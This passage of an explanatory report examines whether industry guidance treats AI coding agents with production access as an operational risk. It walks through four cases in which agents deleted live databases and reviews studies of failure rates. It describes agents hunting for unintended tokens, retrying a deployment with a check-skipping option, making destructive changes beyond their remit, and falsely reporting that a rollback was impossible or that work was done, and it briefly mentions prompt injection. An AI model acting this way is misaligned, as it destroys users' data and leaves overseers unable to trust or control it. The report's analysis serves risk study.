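# AI coding agents with production access: is this a recognised operational risk in current industry guidance?

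## What is production access, and when does a risk count as recognised?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs actions (commands, file edits, calls to other services) in a loop to complete a software task. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. Earlier coding assistants suggested text that a programmer could accept or ignore, but agents carry out the work themselves. Some can reach production, meaning the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on, and several have damaged such systems during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Companies also lost databases before agents existed, so existing rules on access and change may already cover this risk, or it may need a name and rules of its own.

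### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's Codex. The agent program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as running a command. The program runs any tool call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

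Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. Without the user specifying any of these steps, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program (the "harness") turns that text into action. An instruction in the prompt can make a harmful command less likely but cannot rule it out, so a limit that holds whatever the model produces has to be in the harness or in the systems it calls. Most products can also ask a person to approve an action before it runs (an "approval prompt"). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the settings range from confirming every action to confirming none.

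Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that this does not undo changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems.

### One company's systems

A hypothetical company of eight people runs online appointment booking for veterinary clinics. Its production environment consists of a website, a few rented cloud servers and a database of every clinic's appointments. Developers try out changes in a staging environment, a near copy filled with invented clinics. If someone wiped the production database, several hundred clinics would not know who was coming in the next day, whereas wiping the staging database would lose the company an afternoon.

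Credentials control access to production. A credential, such as a password, proves to a system that a request is allowed. Programs often use an access token, a long string of characters sent with each request. Whoever holds the token can do whatever the cloud provider permits for that token. If a developer and an agent share a token, the provider can't tell which of them sent a request.

A company that uses infrastructure as code describes its servers and databases in text files. A tool then changes what exists in the cloud to match the files, so deleting a few lines of text can delete a live database the next time the tool runs. Backups are the last defence, and they only help if the credential that can delete the database cannot also delete the backups.

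Rules for keeping these environments apart are older than coding agents. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires businesses that handle card payments to separate production from development and testing, and to enforce the separation with access controls. If the booking company took card payments and used one token for both staging and production, its two environments would not be separate in practice. Ji and colleagues cite a similar real case from 2026, in which an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm.

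### Routes into production

The most visible way for an agent to get production access is for someone to give it a credential on purpose. For example, a developer at the booking company gives the agent the database password to find out why appointments load slowly. Vendors support this kind of access. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, its cloud agents run in a virtual machine that holds the code, any secrets the customer has configured, and network access. But a credential supplied for one step is usually available at every step. Anthropic explains in its documentation for cloud sessions that configured values become environment variables (named settings that the operating system passes to programs), which any command the agent runs can read. It advises customers not to put credentials there.

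An agent can also inherit access that nobody decided to grant it. On a laptop, it normally runs under the developer's own account. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the developer is logged in to the cloud provider with rights to delete servers, the agent has those rights too. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting that controls which environment variables reach the commands Codex runs. The setting can exclude, for example, every variable whose name begins with the prefix for Amazon's cloud, but somebody has to know that the inherited secrets are there.

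A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, but it restricts only the tools that run inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the product's own command tool, while tools supplied by outside servers must enforce their own limits. The booking company could restrict the agent's command line and still leave the agent a database connector with full rights.

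An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. At the booking company, a script that a former contractor wrote two years ago might contain a production token. That token would not appear in a list of the permissions the booking company has granted to its agents. Production access therefore has to mean any route by which an agent can change production, including credentials it was never meant to have.

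It also complicates least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The company can apply the rule perfectly to the agent's own account and still leave the old token in the script.

The last route is through the deployment pipeline, the automation that tests new code and installs it on the live servers. The pipeline holds its own powerful credentials, so an agent with no production credential can still change production if it can start a deployment, change the pipeline's settings or edit the infrastructure files. Anthropic gives the example of an agent whose deployment command failed a preliminary check, and which then tried again with an option that skipped the check.

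### Direct action and faulty released code

Coding agents can also harm production in a slower and more familiar way, by writing bad code. Suppose an agent writes a function that sometimes books two dogs into the same slot. A developer reads it and misses the error, the tests pass, and the pipeline installs it. Clinics then get double bookings, but the company's normal release process could have caught the fault, and reinstalling the previous version prevents more of them.

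By contrast, when an agent runs a delete command against the live database, no reviewer sees the command unless an approval prompt appears, no test runs beforehand, and reinstalling old code does not bring the appointments back. The question here is whether industry guidance recognises the risk of this kind of direct action. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also identifies the move from suggesting changes to executing them as the main source of the hazards it studies.

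The rules for released code are already detailed. The PCI Security Standards Council requires a review of custom software before release, documented approval for every change to production, and procedures for returning to a secure state if a change fails. These requirements all assume some time between writing a change and making it, but an agent with a live credential can make a change as soon as it writes it.

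Changes made through a pipeline can be harder to classify. If an agent edits an infrastructure file and the pipeline applies the edit at once, the change has gone through the normal process without being checked. A pipeline change is best treated as direct action unless a check outside the agent's control stood between the agent's output and the live system. That check can be automated, since the Council accepts automated code review as well as human review.

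### Accident, attack and operational risk

"Operational risk" has a settled meaning in banking. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. This includes legal risk but not strategic or reputational risk. The definition binds banks, but it works well enough for the booking company. If an agent wipes the company's database, the failures are of process (nobody had to approve the command), people (someone left a token in a script) and systems. The refunds and the cost of rebuilding the data count as loss, but the damage to the company's reputation with the clinics does not.

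An agent's accident in production easily fits the general definition of operational risk, but it is harder to say which kind of operational risk it is. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* contains a table that sorts losses by type of event. Damage from hacking falls under external fraud. An error in maintaining data, or the misoperation of a model or system, falls under "execution, delivery and process management". Software failure falls under business disruption. The table has no entry for AI agents, and an agent's deletion of live data could plausibly go into either of the last two categories.

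The table separates accidents from attacks, a distinction that matters just as much for agents. Al Hasan and Biswas use "operational safety" for unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use, as opposed to malicious exploitation. Operational risk is broader and covers both. The attack that most concerns people who work with agents is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. An attacker might hide such instructions in a bug report that appears to come from a clinic.

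Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.
- It misjudges the blast radius, meaning how much one action can damage, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- A prompt injection redirects it.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

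Overeager behaviour and misjudged blast radius are accidents, and prompt injection is an attack. Misalignment does not fit neatly into either category. The company argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. A token that cannot delete the production database does protect it regardless of why the agent tried, but other defences work only against particular causes. A filter that looks for hostile instructions in web pages will not stop an agent from misreading "clean up the old bookings" from its own user. Guidance written entirely about attackers can therefore seem thorough while only partly covering accidents. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison treated accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and said that he worried more about injection.

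### Four tests of recognition

Four criteria help settle whether guidance recognises a risk: whether it names the risk, lists it as its own entry, gives controls specific to it, and attaches a duty to it.

Phishing, in which attackers pose as a trusted sender to get passwords or other sensitive information, shows how the tests work. The card payment standard covers it fully.

| Test | What would fall short | Phishing in the card payment standard |
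|---|---|---|
| Named | A warning about online threats in general | The Council defines phishing and describes how attackers go about it |
| Own entry | A sentence in a section on something else | Section 5.4 deals with phishing alone |
| Specific controls | Measures that suit almost any risk, such as keeping logs | Checks against forged sender addresses, filters for phishing emails, training in how to spot them |
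| Duty | Advice to "consider" a measure | Protection against phishing has been mandatory since 31 March 2025, and assessors check for it |

Phishing clearly passes the test, but the duty is limited. A business must have processes and automated mechanisms that detect phishing and protect staff from it. The PCI Security Standards Council encourages particular techniques, such as checks on sender addresses, as good practice, but a business may choose others. The duty covers only staff with access to systems within the standard's scope, while extending protection to the whole organisation is a recommendation.

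The tests apply to one document at a time, and the same risk can get different results in different documents. Phishing, for example, has no line of its own in the Basel table of loss events. A risk can also be named without getting its own entry. In a note to the same table, the Basel Committee explains that climate-related losses may fall under several existing categories, and suggests that banks flag these losses so they can still find them. Climate-related losses therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Flagging is one way to handle a cause that cuts across categories.

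General rules can cover a risk without passing the first three tests. The card standard's requirement to separate production from testing does not mention agents, but it would have kept many agents with a staging task out of production. Some people think this implied coverage is enough. The Financial Times blamed AI for a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. Amazon sells such AI tools and has an interest in that explanation, but the argument does not depend on who makes it, because narrowing an overly broad permission works whether a person or a tool is using it. The safeguards Amazon added afterwards included mandatory peer review for production access, which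 is also a general control.

Names and entries still matter in practice. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) warns that a bank that classifies its operational risks inconsistently is more likely to miss some of them, or to leave nobody responsible for monitoring and controlling them. At the booking company, one person might manage cloud permissions and another might choose the coding tools. Each could do the job well and still assume that the other was responsible for the old token in the script.

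## What has happened when coding agents reached live systems?

Public sources give enough detail to reconstruct four cases between July 2025 and April 2026 in which a coding agent damaged a live system with no sign of an attacker. In three, the agent deleted a database, and the data was eventually recovered each time. The parties mostly agree on what the agent did but disagree about who or what was at fault.

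| Case | Agent | Route to production | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Replit's agent | Development and live versions shared one database | About 2,400 records | Data restored with a rollback |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Amazon's Kiro | An engineer's role with overly broad permissions | One service in one region | Service back, reportedly after 13 hours |
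| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Claude Code | The developer's own cloud access | All live infrastructure, including 2.5 years of course records | Data back after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | A token in an unrelated file | Live database and the backups the company could see | Data back by 27 April |

### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building a web app for it on Replit, a browser-based platform where an AI agent writes and runs the software. The app kept a database of executives and their companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so it depended on the agent following instructions. The agent also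 worked directly on live data because the app's development and live versions shared one database, though Lemkin had assumed each had its own.

When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then generated a false message that Replit's rollback feature could not restore them. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas Fast Company, in a passage reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery.

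Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data, called this "unacceptable", and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. SaaStr took some of the blame for never checking whether its own were separate.

The Stack was more sceptical, pointing out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was a grand word for a pet project. This is a fair reason to doubt how much harm the deletion did. It doesn't change how the deletion happened, since the agent would have had the same access if thousands of customers had depended on the data.

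### Amazon's Kiro

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the main source for the Kiro case, cites four unnamed people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer. According to these people, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers did not ask for approval. Employees said the company treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions.

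Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called this an access control issue and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. According to TechTarget, the newspaper's report appeared on 19 February 2026 and Amazon replied publicly the next day. Amazon's reply stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries and no effect on computing, storage or databases. It called the interruption brief without giving a duration, and did not deny that Kiro had carried out the change. The two accounts are therefore compatible, with an overly broad role allowing the deletion and an agent choosing deletion to complete its task.

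The accounts conflict more directly over a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI product, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first responded that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if an internal disruption does not count as affecting AWS. The story also changed as other outlets repeated it. The Standard placed both outages in December, although the Financial Times had dated only one of them to that month.

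The Kiro event is the least certain of the four cases because Amazon has published no technical post-mortem. The Stack also noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the review rule it introduced in response, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

In March 2026, a related dispute arose over outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), CNBC found that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

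These outages may have come from faulty code that went through a normal release, so they are weak evidence about direct action by agents. The note is more useful as evidence that the risk is recognised, since people inside one of the world's largest operators of online systems described its AI safeguards as unfinished, at least for a time.

### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, give the fullest account of any of the four cases.

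Grigorev manages his servers with Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. Terraform keeps a state file, which is a record of everything it has already created. If that file is missing, Terraform treats the existing servers as if they did not exist and tries to build them all again. The deletion took about an hour to unfold:

1. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform project as his live course platform. Claude Code had recommended a separate project.
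2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips approval prompts, and it had created some of them before he could stop it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. The agent began removing them through Amazon's command-line tool.
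4. Meanwhile he copied over an archive from the old computer, which contained the real state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder and replaced the current state file. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, as a simpler way to finish. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automated snapshots also disappeared, which Grigorev had not expected. He paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that was invisible in his console. They used it to restore the database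 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He told Rootly that he did not blame Claude, but that he would not have made the same mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked a production state file into the working folder and then run a destroy command. The incident weakens the argument for relying on human approval as the main safeguard. The agent proposed a command, and Grigorev, an expert who teaches Terraform, accepted it without knowing the crucial fact that the state file had changed.

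According to the post-mortem, Grigorev stopped Claude Code from running commands or writing files in his Terraform work, and he now runs every destructive action himself. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), published later, incorrectly reports that none of his preventive measures involved changes to the agent.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The day after the company's production data was deleted, its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

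PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its cloud provider. The token also gave full authority over the company's Railway account, including the power to delete storage volumes. The agent used it to send a single command to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's system ran the command without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

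The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. In his post of 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", called 23 April the day before the incident, and referred to Friday. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* also give 24 April.

Accounts of the data loss differ mainly because they were written at different times. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. Restoring it got his customers working again, but without their recent bookings. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes the situation at that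 stage.

Railway then recovered the deleted data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also places the old backup before the recovery. On 4 May, Chandler still described the three-month-old backup as the final outcome, in an article that also quotes Railway's spokesperson saying the company had restored the data.

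In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery but did not say publicly that it was complete, so full recovery is the best reading of the evidence but depends on Railway's account. The remaining harm was a weekend of disruption and any work needed to merge the restored records with those that customers had created in the meantime.

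Crane blamed Cursor for marketing safeguards that failed and blamed Railway even more. He and Railway disagree on three points:

- **Backups.** Crane said that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting one deleted both, and he quoted Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site, and that the deletion command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both can be right. Crane lost every recent backup he could see, and Railway had copies he could not see.
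- **Token permissions.** Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and PocketOS had created one that covered its whole account. He conceded that Railway's process made the broadest option the easiest to choose.
- **Immediate deletion.** Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet in a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that this command deleted data immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through Railway's web dashboard. Railway has since extended the window to the command.

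Railway's spokesperson told Chandler that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Others blamed PocketOS for letting an agent near anything critical. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

In both the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the customer recovered the data from a copy that the cloud provider held without the customer's knowledge. A company could not safely plan on such a copy existing, so both customers came closer to permanent data loss than the outcomes suggest.

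### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted. Its reply contained a list of safety rules and a statement that it had broken all of them, including a rule against guessing. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record", and many headlines repeated it. Replit's agent had produced similar text nine months earlier, including a statement that it had "panicked".

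These texts are not evidence of motive. A model generates its reply from the conversation so far, including the commands it issued and their results. It can therefore describe what happened fairly accurately, but the reasons it gives are newly generated and may have played no part in the original action. Live Science makes a similar objection and adds that AI agents can produce text that appeases the user. Lemkin's question invited agreement. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked the agent to confirm that it had wiped the whole database during a freeze and without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. Since it was wrong about a basic fact about the system it was running on, there is little reason to trust its account of its own state.

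The PocketOS text is still useful evidence of the agent's instructions. It quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Crane says this matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. The rule was surely meant to cover more than its wording, and a careful engineer would have understood that. But deleting a cloud volume doesn't involve a git command, so the quoted rule doesn't fully support the claim that the agent broke an explicit ban on what it did.

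### Disputes over the cause

Arguments about blame tend to confuse why the agent attempted an action with why the system let it succeed. The evidence on why the systems let these actions succeed is good, because the companies have conceded the main points. Replit conceded that an agent in development could delete production data, Amazon that a role was too broad, and Railway that a token covered the whole account. The evidence on why the agents attempted them is much weaker. Lemkin did not publish his prompts, the account of Kiro's reasoning comes from unnamed people, and Crane's explanation relies on the agent's own text.

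Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Abdelwahab thinks the tool matters. He argues that a person knows why they are typing a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. He adds that agents often fail to distinguish staging from production, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Amazon and Railway each have an interest in the explanation they give.

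The PocketOS case supports Abdelwahab on one point, because the token was already in a file, with the same excessive powers, before the agent found it. A developer with a credential problem in staging could also have searched the company's files for another token and used it to delete a volume, but that would have been strange. So the broad token made the deletion possible and the agent made it much more likely, though four cases are too few to show how much more likely.

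The wide use of agents does not by itself show that an agent caused a particular outage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed for nearly a day and cut off 450 million users. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that Microsoft traced the failure to two bugs in its network software, not to an agent. One had gone unnoticed for three months and the other had appeared the day before the failure. On 13 November, a router problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations.

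US officials ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of that week's outages. They suspected the cause was companies patching software on a much larger scale than before, partly because AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities. If they are right, AI contributed to the outages by giving administrators more urgent work, which is a different risk from an agent with a live credential.

### How incident databases classify these cases

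The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has entries for both PocketOS and Replit (*Incident 1152*). A machine sorted both entries using a classification of AI risks from MIT and gave them identical labels. The domain is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and the subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness". Both incidents are also labelled as unintentional, occurring after deployment, and caused mainly by the AI.

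The label "unintentional" correctly separates these cases from attacks. But the subdomain is broad enough to cover many failures unconnected to live systems, and the labels do not record how the agent got its access. The PocketOS description mentions a broadly scoped token, but a reader cannot use the labels to find all cases involving such a token. The database's automatic suggestions of incidents similar to PocketOS include a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017. A human editor linked the Replit case to a closer match, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files.

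The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor. It counts an event as an "AI incident" if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain harms, including harm to property. Its entries *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both qualify because of harm to property, and both list economic and reputational harm. Each entry also gives the business function involved as "ICT management and information security", which is about the closest label in either database to operational risk.

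The OECD entries contain factual errors. The Replit entry gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for its classification, although Lemkin got his data back. The PocketOS entry describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. The 30 hours in Crane's post refers to the time Railway had gone without telling him whether recovery was possible, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. The entry also lists real estate as an affected industry, perhaps because a model misread the word "rental".

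The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* offers a likely explanation. Language models select events from news coverage, then write each event's summary and labels from three articles when the event enters the monitor. The system collects further articles for only four days. Early reports of a disaster can therefore determine the entry before anyone knows the outcome. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information and that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

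The AI Incident Database also depends largely on published reports. Its PocketOS entry rests on three news articles, with a link to Crane's post, and its Replit entry rests on five. The Kiro case became public because employees told a newspaper about it, though according to Amazon it had prompted no customer inquiries. Grigorev and Crane chose to publish accounts of their own failures. A company that can restore its database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, so the number of entries can't be used to estimate how often agents damage live systems.

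## How often do coding agents take harmful actions without being attacked?

The four cases show how an agent can damage a live system, but not how often agents do so. No public study gives a rate for agents with production access. The closest evidence comes from bug reports, logs of working sessions, laboratory tests and surveys of managers. Their headline figures range from 0.07% to 89%, mainly because they count different things.

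### Failures that users reported

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure. That left 789 issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. They rated 176 as high in severity and 150 as critical.

An incident could fall under more than one type. In 221 incidents the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 134 it carried out a destructive operation, such as deleting files or data without permission, and in 100 it got around an access control. In 86 it reported work that it had not done, which the study labels "deception" without implying intent. The consequences included a degraded system in 411 incidents, data loss in 170 and a security breach in 101.

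These counts cover much more than production. In one incident the study lists as critical, an agent deleted over 3,000 lines of working code. In another, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for 35 megabytes of development data, which the developer discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill. Neither incident took down a live service. The study also counts lost source code and local files as "data loss", without separating them from customer data.

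Of the 16,586 issues, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed safety failure. This is not the share of agent runs that go wrong, because people rarely file an issue when a task goes well. Popular tools also attract more reports than obscure ones, however safe they are. Al Hasan and Biswas accept that their data cannot give the probability of failure for any kind of task.

They are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their evidence is that bug fixing and system setup account for over 65% of incidents, and that about two thirds of the failures in each were high or critical in severity. The first figure may only reflect what people use agents for. The second measures the severity of reported failures, so it is useful for showing that these are worse in tasks that change things, but it does not show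 that such tasks fail more often.

### Logs of ordinary work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, started from working sessions instead of complaints, which brings them closer to measuring how often problems occur. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, all of which developers had chosen to make public. A language model searched each session for episodes where the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed episodes that the log did not support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

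Most episodes were minor. In 90.5%, the developer lost only time or trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, was the damage hard to reverse. These included finalising a release without confirmation, and rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

The 0.07% is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong. Across all sessions, the 11 episodes come to roughly one per 1,900 sessions. This is the closest figure to a rate of serious harm in everyday use, but it is a poor guide to harm in production, because the study did not record which agents could reach a live system. Its closest label is damage to "external state", which applied to about 49 episodes. That label does not cover every case of harm to a live system, since the researchers put one agent's deployment of the wrong page to a live website under "project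 state".

Among episodes that caused damage, 7.8% of those in command-line sessions affected external state, compared with 1.6% of those in code-editor sessions. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because command-line agents do more deployment work and make more calls to outside services. The two kinds of session also involved different agents and tasks, so the command line itself may not be the cause.

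There are several reasons to distrust the small number of serious cases:

- **Missing companies.** Developers who publish their logs are probably early adopters working on open projects. The study says little about private companies, where most valuable production systems are.
- **Missing failures.** An episode counts only if the developer objected during the conversation. If an agent deleted a table and nobody noticed until the next day, the log would contain nothing to find.
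- **Unreliable severity labels.** A language model assigned the labels, and it matched human experts on only 64% of a sample of 100. If it had missed serious damage in just one of every thousand other episodes, the true number of hard-to-reverse cases would be about 27 instead of 11.

The developers were also watching the agents. In 91.5% of the cases where the log shows a fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage therefore applies to supervised agents and may not hold for agents working alone.

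### Vague instructions

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that Ji and colleagues built, measures what agents do when an innocent request leaves out something important. It contains 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, software vulnerability or tool behaviour. For each family the researchers wrote one fully explicit request and derived 31 variants from it by changing the wording along three axes:

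- **Intent clarity**, with four levels: how plainly the request states the action.
- **Target certainty**, with four levels: how precisely it identifies the thing to act on.
- **Blast radius**, with two levels: whether the action affects something contained, or something shared or in production.

This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action are the same in every version, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

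One family involves deleting stale branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code that nobody needs any more. Suppose the booking company has a finished branch called "reminders-2024" and another called "invoices-2024" that a colleague still uses. A request to delete "reminders-2024" is clear, but a request to delete "the old one" could mean either. After the run, a program compares the state of the repository with a list of what should and should not have changed:

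| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Deletes only "reminders-2024" | Safe success |
| Deletes "invoices-2024" | Wrong target |
| Deletes "reminders-2024" with a command that also removes other branches | Over scope |
| Deletes nothing and asks which branch the user means | No boundary crossed |

"Wrong target" and "over scope" can both apply to the same run, and either one counts as crossing a boundary. The program scores the result, not the decision, so an agent that guesses the right branch gets a safe success, and the results understate how often agents guess.

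The summary at the top of the paper gives the main finding as 55.8–67.8% "of runs" crossing at least one boundary. The introduction gives the same range for "acted runs", meaning only those in which the agent did something. The paper's detailed results show that the introduction is right:

| Agent and model | Runs in which it acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs in which it acted |
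|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

Measured over all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The higher range shows how often an action was wrong once the agent took it, while this lower one gives agents credit for stopping. The results also include a column for runs in which nothing relevant happened. By the paper's definitions, this column, the safe successes and the boundary crossings should add up to 100%, but they total between 115% and 121%. The figures in the table above are consistent with one another.

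Unclear targets led to the most harm. Agents that acted chose a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the request named the object in full, and 75.1% of the time when the wording was vaguest. Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. This is the study's most worrying result for production access, because it suggests that telling an agent it is working on something important may not make it more careful. However, the test changed only the wording of the request and compared only two levels of blast radius.

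The program running the model also affected how often it asked clarifying questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex, but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

None of these percentages predicts what would happen at a real company. The researchers switched approval prompts off, so nobody could stop a command. The agents worked in isolated containers, with a real copy of git but simulated versions of heavier services such as Kubernetes, which manages applications across many servers. The models were small or older. Above all, the researchers chose the mix of prompts, and three quarters of the prompts did not identify the target uniquely. Real requests may be vague much less often.

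Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test" and say the rates do not predict how often incidents happen where people approve actions. They are right about the prediction, but "lower bound" is hard to defend because the test left out things, such as approval prompts and knowledge of the organisation, that would mostly make mistakes rarer.

### Requests that invite overreach

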